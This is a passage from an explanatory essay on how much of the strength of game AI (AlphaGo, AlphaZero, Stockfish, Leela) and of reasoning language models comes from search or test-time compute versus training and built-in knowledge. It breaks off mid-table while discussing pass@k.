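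These losses can't be used to divide up the credit, because how much each part adds depends on which others are present. Starting from rollouts alone, the policy network adds 959 points and the value network 620, but together they add 1,433, which is 146 less than the sum of their separate gains. Starting from the value network alone, the policy network adds 522 and rollouts add 422, but together they add 1,235, which is 291 more than the sum. The ratings are also less exact than they look, since the full program won at least 95 per cent of its games against the other versions.

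The last row doesn't isolate the contribution of search, because DeepMind removed the value network and the rollouts along with it. The drop of 1,373 points measures the loss of all three. The policy network alone was still stronger than Fuego (1,148) and Pachi (1,298), the best open-source program, but weaker than Crazy Stone. The network improved by reinforcement learning scored 80 per cent against the original. If that is worth about 241 points, even this network would have reached only about 1,760.

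### How much was hardware?

In a second test, DeepMind varied the hardware and gave each version two seconds per move.

| Version | CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| Single machine | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| Single machine | 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| Single machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| Distributed | 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| Distributed | 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| Distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
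| Distributed | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 Elo points, but going from eight GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, added only 250. That is about 180 points for each tenfold increase in hardware, somewhat less than the 246 in Thompson and colleagues' regression.

The version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage (2016) argued that people should adjust this achievement for hardware, data and effort before crediting the new algorithms. AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the two best commercial programs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. Other programs were already improving quickly by adding neural networks.

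The share of AlphaGo's lead that came from extra hardware depends on which machine counts as ordinary. AlphaGo's distributed version was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. Extra hardware supplied 250 of those points (21 per cent) if the ordinary machine is the one with eight GPUs, and 959 (79 per cent) if it is the one with a single GPU.

The second figure overstates hardware's contribution. AlphaGo had two seconds per move in that test, while Crazy Stone's rating came from games at five seconds per move. Crazy Stone also had no neural networks to run on GPUs, so adding eight GPUs would not have helped it. AlphaGo's GPUs were valuable only because they ran its networks, which would have been impractical without them. Brundage wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen run on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, which would have shown how much hardware could improve the older method, but nobody seems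 to have tried it.

He also extended the trend in DeepMind's hardware table to five minutes per move and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had meanwhile enlarged the networks and trained them for longer, so the win doesn't show that the extra thinking time alone would have been enough.

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind preferred to compare AlphaGo with Deep Blue. They pointed out that AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo made up for this by choosing positions "more intelligently" and evaluating them more precisely, which they thought was perhaps closer to how people play.

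AlphaGo evaluated fewer positions than Deep Blue but used more computation. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had. If this estimate and the comparison of positions are both roughly right, AlphaGo used more than ten million times as much computation on each position. The 7,500 figure is very rough. It adds the chips of two versions of AlphaGo, which makes it too high, but it also counts each of Google's specialised neural-network chips (TPUs) as only 16 ordinary processors, when one contains about 65,000 multipliers.

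Their long-run figures for Go are surprisingly similar to those for chess. Computing power in Go roughly doubled each year after 1990. At 246 points per tenfold increase, that would add 74 points a year, while ratings have risen by an average of 84 a year since the 1970s. In chess, the same calculation attributes 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year to hardware. By this calculation, hardware supplies about 90 per cent of the progress in both games. As in chess, though, the regression counts part of the effect of new methods, here Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks, as an effect of hardware, because those methods arrived while computers were getting faster.

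### Training without human games

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and learned entirely by playing itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how the program uses a single network to output both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. It uses no rollouts.

For every move in its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations. Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent, but the search visited A 320 times and B 1,120 times. Training then pushed the network's probabilities toward 20 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B. It also pushed the estimate of the winner toward the actual result. In symbols, training reduced

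loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

where z is the result, v the predicted result, π the share of visits that each move received, and p the network's probability for that move. The improved network then guided the next searches, which gave it better targets to imitate.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it against the earlier versions at five seconds per move:

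| Version | Hardware used to play | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 176 GPUs | Yes | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 48 TPUs | Yes | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4 TPUs | Yes | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | No | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | Not stated | No | 3055 |

AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee but used a twelfth as many TPUs, so faster hardware during play can't explain the improvement. One cause was the network's design. DeepMind trained four designs on the same self-play games and used the same search with each. A newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

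Training on human games proved unnecessary, and perhaps even a handicap. DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on expert moves. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day of training.

### What the gap of 2,130 points measures

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating drops from 5,185 to 3,055. Searching during play accounts for the 2,130-point difference, but the remaining 3,055 points also depend on search, because the network acquired its knowledge by imitating earlier searches. If the 29 million training games averaged 150 moves, AlphaGo Zero ran about seven trillion simulations before its first rated game.

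The 2,130 points also depend on the network. Each simulation uses it to choose moves and judge positions, and the same search with a poor network would presumably have reached a much lower rating. The version without search picked the move with the highest probability and ignored the network's estimate of the winner. Some of the gap therefore comes from knowledge that was already in the network but couldn't be used without search.

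A fairer test would be to train a second network of the same design with the same amount of computation but no search, and then have both networks play with and without search. DeepMind's closest equivalent to that second network is the 2015 policy network that learned from self-play without search, which was rated at roughly 1,760. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated about 1,300 points higher, but it also had a better design and far more training.

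### Paying for strength in advance

AlphaGo Zero could play on four TPUs because DeepMind had already done so much computation to train it. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the training compute of the largest AI systems grew 300,000-fold between those two programs. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* calculates that AlphaGo Zero's final training run would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, but perhaps a tenth of that at Google's own costs.

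In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search during play. The game was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, and played 2,800 snapshots saved during training against one another. Until play became nearly perfect, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points.

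He then varied the number of positions searched per move from 1 to 512 on a 9-by-9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in compute used during play. With ten times the training, a network that had needed to search 480 positions per move could play equally well by searching only 32. More training can replace search in this way until the network searches a single position per move.

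Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. Search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. But a program is trained once and searches at every move, so heavy training makes more sense for a program that will play many games.

The rate of 10 to 15 comes from small networks on a small board. Jones trained all of them with a search of 64 positions, so his "training compute" already includes search. Later work supports the general pattern of steady gains from training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training compute and rating in Connect Four and Pentago.

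Better methods can also reduce the computation needed for training. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's work, took about 74 years of GPU time to train. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which passed ELF's strength after 1.4 years of GPU time, about a fiftieth as much. Both used the same model of GPU, so faster chips don't explain the difference.

Wu made some of these savings by varying the length of KataGo's searches. The network needs many games to learn who is winning, because each game gives it only one result, and it needs long searches to learn which moves are good. KataGo ran 600 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and learned move choices only from the long searches. This averaged 225 simulations per move, so KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games with the same computation as it could with 600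 simulations on every move.

KataGo's developers kept training it after the first 1.4 years of GPU time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at over 15,000 days of GPU time, about 30 times the original run. The efficient method let KataGo match ELF with little computation, but reaching the top level of play still took a lot.

The efficiency gains may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest model for efficient training, but warns that the best balance between finishing games and searching positions may differ in chess.

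### How much did people build in?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa" (from a blank slate). Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that its developers had built in much of what made it work. They gave it the rules and Monte Carlo tree search. They chose convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board, and programmed in the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. Several members of the team also knew Go well.

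The two sides largely agree on the facts, since Silver and colleagues themselves listed the rules, the grid and the symmetries as built in. They used "without human knowledge" to mean without human games or strategy. Marcus asked where the program's ability came from, and the built-in structure is part of the answer. DeepMind gained 1,200 points by changing the network's design while keeping the training games fixed, which supports him.

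Marcus's case for tree search is less direct. He noted that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had no built-in rules or search, and guessed that it would have failed at Go. He suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried it and not reported the failure.

Hand-written knowledge of Go itself seems to be easier to replace. The 2015 policy network received 48 grids of information about each position, including how close each group was to capture. When DeepMind cut these to four, which showed little more than the stones, AlphaGo won only 15 per cent of its games against the standard version, a loss of about 300 rating points. AlphaGo Zero received only the stones and the recent moves, and still became far stronger. Yet Wu found that KataGo learned significantly faster when it was given some Go-specific inputs, and also when it was trained to predict who would own each point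 at the end of the game. A program trained only on final results needs more games, and so more computation, to learn where on the board a game was lost.

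## What became of chess knowledge once machines learned it?

In 2017 DeepMind applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, where programs already played far better than people. The new program, AlphaZero, used the same network design for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It left out the parts of the method that suited only Go, such as treating a rotated board as equivalent to the original. Its network also predicted the expected score instead of the chance of winning, because many chess games end in draws.

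AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish was built much like Deep Blue, using alpha-beta search and scoring positions by adding up weighted, hand-written features such as king safety and pawn structure.

### Two matches with Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The paper called AlphaZero's selective approach arguably more "human-like" and traced it to Shannon, whose Type B programs were also selective.

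Critics objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) names the time limit of one minute per move as one of the biggest complaints. Stockfish also had little memory for its transposition table, and AlphaZero ran on Google's TPUs. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) describes a longer match that DeepMind played in early 2018. The figure for Stockfish's memory in that match comes from the Chessprogramming wiki, and the rating leads below come from applying the Elo formula to the scores.

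| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time allowed | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's transposition table | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's rating lead | 100 | 52 |

The lead fell by about half, more than chance would explain. The new conditions probably helped Stockfish, but longer games also tend to produce more draws, which shrink any rating gap.

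AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, though the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White. Some of those wins may have come from DeepMind adding a little randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves so that the programs wouldn't keep repeating the same game.

In another test, AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to chess24, Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had only a thirtieth. AlphaZero's lead of 52 rating points looks small, but it was therefore worth somewhere between a tenfold and a thirtyfold difference in thinking time, or three to five doublings.

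The longer match didn't settle the complaint about hardware, and perhaps no match could. Both programs had 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs, which Stockfish can't use. DeepMind compared each TPU to a Titan V graphics card, and ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* pointed out that a $1,200 consumer card was nearly as fast. So AlphaZero didn't play on a supercomputer, but like AlphaGo it did far more computation on each position than an alpha-beta program.

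The match conditions also leave out the computation used for training. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours to generate AlphaZero's practice games. The four TPUs in the playing machine would have needed about 15 months to do the same work.

The knowledge AlphaZero learned differed in places from the knowledge people had written into Stockfish. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan discuss its games in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The program seemed to value material less than other programs did, and would give up pieces early for an advantage that took many moves to appear.

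### A network small enough for fast search

Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method as an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0). Stockfish's developers instead kept alpha-beta search and, in August 2020, added a neural network small enough to run inside it. They took the idea for this network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", from shogi programs.

The saving comes from the network's first layer. Its inputs are simple facts, such as "white knight on g1", and each true fact adds a fixed list of learned weights to a running total. When the knight moves to f3, the program doesn't have to add up the whole board again:

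new totals = old totals − weights for "knight on g1" + weights for "knight on f3"

With 30 pieces on the board, this takes one subtraction and one addition of a list instead of 30 additions. A capture takes one more subtraction. The program then runs the remaining layers in full, but they are small. (In practice the facts also depend on where the king stands, so a king move requires more recalculation.)

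Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 93 rating points in 60,000 quick games on one processor thread, and 89 points in 40,000 somewhat longer games on eight. According to *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, the network also halved the program's speed, from about 100 million to 50 million positions per second. The better evaluation would therefore have gained more than 93 points if both versions had searched the same number of positions. Schaeffer had studied this kind of trade between knowledge and speed in the 1980s, and on a 2020 computer the added knowledge helped far more than the lost speed hurt.

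The developers trained the network on millions of positions that Stockfish had scored with a search of moderate depth. Suppose a position looks level, but a search finds that White wins a pawn four plies later. The training label is then about one pawn, and the network learns to give the position a similar score without searching. Later searches therefore use evaluations that already contain some of the results of earlier ones.

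Hand-written knowledge went into those labels too. According to the forum discussion *will Tcec allow Stockfish with a Leela net to play?*, the first labels combined the hand-written evaluation with self-play results. Later labels came from the network trained on those first ones, and then from Leela. The training data for Stockfish 14 mixed billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. By 2026, the developers of Stockfish 19 were using a Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions.

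Leela depends on GPUs, while Stockfish still plays on ordinary processors. In the 2025 forum discussion of computer chess, a participant called mclane argued that Stockfish's network was nonetheless a side effect of Leela's use of GPUs. Another participant, John Kominek, described hardware and software as a "causal loop" that nobody can fully unwind. Stockfish's network is another gain that a swap test would credit to software alone, even if GPUs helped bring it about.

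In July 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation, which by then made up about a quarter of the code. According to their notes in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, the program used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a fast, rough score was enough. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about two points in three tests of 100,000 games each. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one developer complained that people could understand the old features and switch them on or off, whereas the network was a "blackbox".

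The test measured only what the old evaluation still added once a network existed. Its two-point result therefore understates the value of years of hand-written knowledge, since the first such network had learned partly from that evaluation.

Developers soon found another way to put chess knowledge into engines. They now choose some of the network's inputs, and training determines how much those inputs matter. Stockfish 18 added "threat inputs", which directly encode which pieces attack or defend which others (Sylwy, 2025, *Stockfish TI is coming*). Version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Each release gained up to about 45 rating points over the one before, though neither gain came from the new inputs alone.

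Stockfish remained the strongest program in the 2026 championship. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it won the final, which ended in April, by 59–41. It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row. Leela had lost the previous final by 57½–42½ and did not reach this one, although it scored 50 per cent against Stockfish in an earlier stage. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, disregarded that result because the two had played so few games.

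AlphaZero's win made DeepMind doubt that alpha-beta was inherently the better search method for chess. Eight years later, the champion engine still uses alpha-beta. It searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines, and it learned its evaluation largely from AlphaZero's open-source successor.

### Chess without search

If a network can store the results of search, it might play well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this at DeepMind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion labels would have taken one processor about 24 years to compute.

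They then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimate of a player's chance of winning after a given move. The network scores each legal move and plays the best one, without searching any further ahead. The largest version had 270 million parameters. It couldn't simply have memorised the answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

The table compares the transformer with other programs in a tournament. For each legal move, the networks listed as having no search evaluated the resulting position once, much as the transformer did.

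| Program | Search during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, which labelled its data | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

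Leela's network without search was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Better knowledge from training had made up for nearly all of that search. But search still added 440 points to Leela's stronger network. The programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so comparisons between them are rough.

The transformer earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People resign lost games, while programs play on. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also be better than people at exploiting the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes.

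The first reason matters because the transformer was bad at finishing games. Its input was only the current position, with no record of any earlier plan. When it rated several moves as completely winning, it might switch between plans and let the game drift toward a draw. To work around this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the transformer's top five moves if all five scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed. They also added a check to avoid some draws by repetition. The rating of 2895 is therefore not quite the rating of a program without search.

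### What the networks contain

A network's chess knowledge is hard to find in its weights, which are just numbers. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind, joined by Vladimir Kramnik, looked for it by probing. They tested whether a simple weighted sum of the numbers inside AlphaZero could predict human concepts that a program can calculate, such as king safety. This worked for many concepts, though AlphaZero had never been given them, and the predictions improved as it trained. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept to choose moves.

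Leela's developers found something similar in the links between squares in their own transformer. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that most of the patterns they examined matched the way a particular piece moves. One pattern picked out the enemy pieces that could reach a given square, although a similar pattern elsewhere in the network wrongly included a knight that could not.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of search in an older Leela network, using tactical puzzles with a single best line. Suppose the solution is a knight check, a forced king move and then a rook move that gives mate. The network outputs only the knight check. The researchers ran it again, replacing its internal numbers for one square with numbers from a slightly different position. Replacing the numbers for the square where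 the rook would land, two plies later, had an unusually large effect on the probability of the knight check. They also trained a probe that could predict the later move from the network's internal numbers.

That is good evidence of looking ahead, at least in puzzles chosen because they require it. Jenner and colleagues did not find the exact procedure or test whether the network compares different lines, as search in the usual sense does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found signs that it does consider several lines. The network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but this distance varied a great deal between positions.

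Even when the network finds a move by looking ahead, it may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, where the network favours the right move partway through its calculation and then abandons it. The look-ahead still worked in those puzzles, but learned preferences overrode it.

The 1997 question of whether a program wins by search or by knowledge no longer has a clear meaning for these networks, because their knowledge consists partly of the results of past searches, and using it can involve something like a new search. Ordinary search still has an advantage because a program can run it longer when a position is difficult, while a network does the same number of steps every time.

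### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on this history in his influential 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that building human knowledge of a subject into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that benefit from more computation eventually do better. He wrote that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows. His first example was chess, where deep search had beaten Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

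This fits well with the 1970s, when full-width search replaced programs that imitated a master's choice of moves. It fits Deep Blue less well, because its builders spent most of the time between the two matches on an evaluation function with largely hand-set weights. Deep Blue had far more computation than its rivals, but people also gave it a great deal of chess knowledge, and nobody has shown that it would have won without that knowledge.

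NNUE is a better example for Sutton, because its learned evaluation made a quarter of Stockfish's code almost useless within three years. But the threat inputs are chess knowledge, and they came after the learned network.

Leela's move from convolutional networks to transformers is a more direct test, because its developers measured each change. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring squares, so it needs at least seven steps to connect opposite corners of the board, while a transformer can connect any two squares in one. The developers then adapted the design to chess, where two distant squares may be closely related if a bishop can move between them. The last column shows how much stronger each network was than the old one, T78, when both played without search.

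| Network | Main change | Computation per position (billions of operations) | Rating gain over T78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | Best convolutional network | 12.5 | – |
| BT1 | Transformer | 5.6 | 13 |
| BT2 | Links between squares adapted to chess | 4.0 | 123 |
| BT3 | More sets of links, and a new input layer | 4.2 | 179 |
| BT4 | Size doubled | 7.6 | 270 |

BT2, with its chess-specific design, gained 110 points over BT1 while using less computation, though not all of the gain came from that design because BT2 also had more sets of links. Doubling the size later added 91 points. The general design alone roughly matched T78 with less than half the computation. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledged that such adaptations allowed Leela's transformers to beat the plainer ones they had built at a similar size, with less computation. Sutton could reply that Leela still had to learn the links themselves,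 and that a large enough plain network might eventually catch up, which nobody has tested.

*Measuring hardware overhang* attributes a stronger claim to Sutton's essay, that growth in computation contributes orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less. Hippke found that better chess algorithms had reduced the computation needed about a hundredfold, which contradicts that claim. But Sutton's argument was about which algorithms win, and another of Hippke's results supports it. On a 200 MHz Pentium, Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000. Stockfish, the hand-written program, was the better choice on a slow machine, and Leela, which learned its chess knowledge, overtook it only as computers improved.

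The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He argued, much as Marcus had about AlphaGo Zero, that these systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved elsewhere, for example into the design of image-recognition networks. He also thought Sutton ignored the cost of enormous datasets and computers, which mattered more now that chips were improving more slowly. Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, made the related objection that although researchers had discarded a lot of human knowledge, the methods that succeeded also depended on the knowledge they kept.

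Leela's results support Brooks and Whiteson on this point, but they don't vindicate the kind of knowledge Sutton was criticising, because Leela's developers didn't program in the value of an exposed king or an open file. The knowledge that has lasted best in chess programs is about what a network should look at, while training now sets the values.

### Are language models an example?

Sutton disagrees with the many people who cite large language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson because they improved so much with scale. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of building in a lot of human knowledge, in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. Earlier that year, he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project,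 had made a similar case in the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience".

That October, Andrej Karpathy responded that Sutton's ideal of learning from scratch may be impractical outside games. Evolution equips animals with a great deal before birth, so they don't learn from scratch. He considered training on human text a crude but workable substitute for evolution, with reinforcement learning added afterwards.

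Sutton worries that a system trained to imitate can't get far beyond what it imitates. DeepMind's chess transformer is consistent with this, since it finished 412 points below the Stockfish that labelled its data. But the first NNUE network also learned partly from Stockfish's scores, and when its developers put it into Stockfish's search, the program beat the version with the old evaluation by about 90 points.

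## Do reasoning models gain from better training or from longer computation?

Language models can also improve in two ways, through more training or through more computation on each answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which had extra training in solving problems and used more computation on each answer by writing out long working first. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. It reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its ordinary model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising with the computation spent on the extra training and also with the computation spent on answering, but the 62-point gain over GPT-4o combines both effects.

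### Learning from checkable answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The result is called a base model. Developers turn it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests.

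*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one algorithm, GRPO, as the usual choice. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each solution then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two solutions out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so any habit that tends to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result, becomes more common.

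The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this kind of training in January 2025, along with its model R1. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to a base model. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so even this simple experiment doesn't separate the effects of better training and longer computation.

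### Three ways to spend computation on an answer

A model can use test-time compute to reason at greater length or to write many separate solutions. A vote among the solutions can then decide the final answer, or a checker can score them and pick the best. OpenAI tried all three methods with o1. Its accuracy on the AIME rose from 74 per cent with one solution to 83 per cent with a vote among 64, and to 93 per cent when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000.

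Voting works when correct answers agree and mistakes differ. Suppose a model gets the right answer 40 per cent of the time and never gives any particular wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time. A vote among 64 solutions will almost always be right. But if the model makes the same mistake half the time, that mistake will usually win the vote, and adding solutions makes the result worse. A checker can avoid this problem if it can recognise a correct solution.

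### Brown's argument from games

Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, had earlier built poker programs that beat top professionals. He has said that letting a poker program compute for about 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's rating was about 5,200 with search and 3,000 without, and Brown similarly estimated that closing that gap through training alone would take about 100,000 times as much training. Language models at the time answered almost immediately, so he expected them to gain a great deal from longer computation.

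Brown's figure for Go implies that each tenfold increase in training adds about 430 rating points. If each increase instead added 500 points, as Jones measured in Hex, closing the gap would take about 18,000 times as much training. Either estimate supports Brown's general point, but both depend on the gains continuing far beyond the largest networks anyone has tested.

Language models differ from game programs in ways that could weaken the argument. A chess program can list every legal move and compute exactly what position each one leads to. A model planning a scientific experiment has no complete list of options, and it may predict their outcomes incorrectly. A chess game also ends with a definite result, while many questions have no answer that a program can check.

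Credit is also harder to divide because training shapes how a reasoning model searches. DeepMind could switch off AlphaGo Zero's search and leave the network unchanged, because the search was separate code. A reasoning model usually searches by writing tokens, and training teaches it when to check a step or try another method, so the longer computation may be useless without the training.

Reasoning models' gains don't always come from longer reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much models' answers changed when the researchers cut the written reasoning short. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and didn't clearly support it, training models to answer without reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training them with it.

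### Equal limits for both models

A fairer comparison gives the base model and the trained model the same token limit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They trained a copy with reinforcement learning and gave both versions 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. The base model's accuracy was 10.0 per cent, and the trained model's was 19.3 per cent.

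Both models had the same token limit, but the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's averaged 3,248, so the base model could have made two attempts with the tokens the trained model used for one. The base model solved 30 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and its overall accuracy was 10 per cent, so it succeeded on those problems about a third of the time. At that rate, two attempts would include a correct answer for about 56 per cent of those problems (1 − (2/3)²), or about 17 per cent of all the problems.

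That is the most a second attempt could achieve, because uneven success rates across problems would lower the figure. Someone would also have to know which of the two answers was correct. On these numbers, the trained model was still ahead at equal computation, but with a perfect checker the base model could have closed up to seven points of the nine-point gap.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for which token choices produced the gain. They let the base model write each answer, but wherever the two models ranked different tokens first, they used the trained model's token. This replaced only about 4 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain. The answers also grew to an average of 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's.

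Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 per cent of the gain from training. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, but inserting such words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest of the gain. Evidently it mattered where the model reconsidered its work, as well as how often. Deep Blue's rules for extending forced lines similarly directed extra search to particular positions.

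These experiments suggest that the base model could already write most of a good solution, and that training changed a few decisions about how to proceed. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the same improvement without any training. Their method favours whole answers that are more probable under the base model, by raising each answer's probability to a power. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. To do this, the program has to rewrite parts of its answer repeatedly, so it uses extra test-time compute instead of training.

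Karan and Du reported that the method came close to reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat it, on tests of maths, coding and science. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect. The method raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but the same models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 10 points higher still. It brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. The method may therefore work best when the base model already gives the correct answer a fairly high probability.

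An expensive training run isn't always necessary, though. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a $4 tuning method that brought a base model of 1.5 billion parameters to 50.2 per cent on MATH-500. A $200 run of reinforcement learning brought the same base model to 49.6 per cent. The difference is three problems, so the two methods worked about equally well on this test.

### Giving the base model more attempts

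If training mostly makes good solutions more likely, a base model should find many of the same solutions when it has enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In this invented example, training makes problem A much easier but stops the model from ever solving problem B:

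| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
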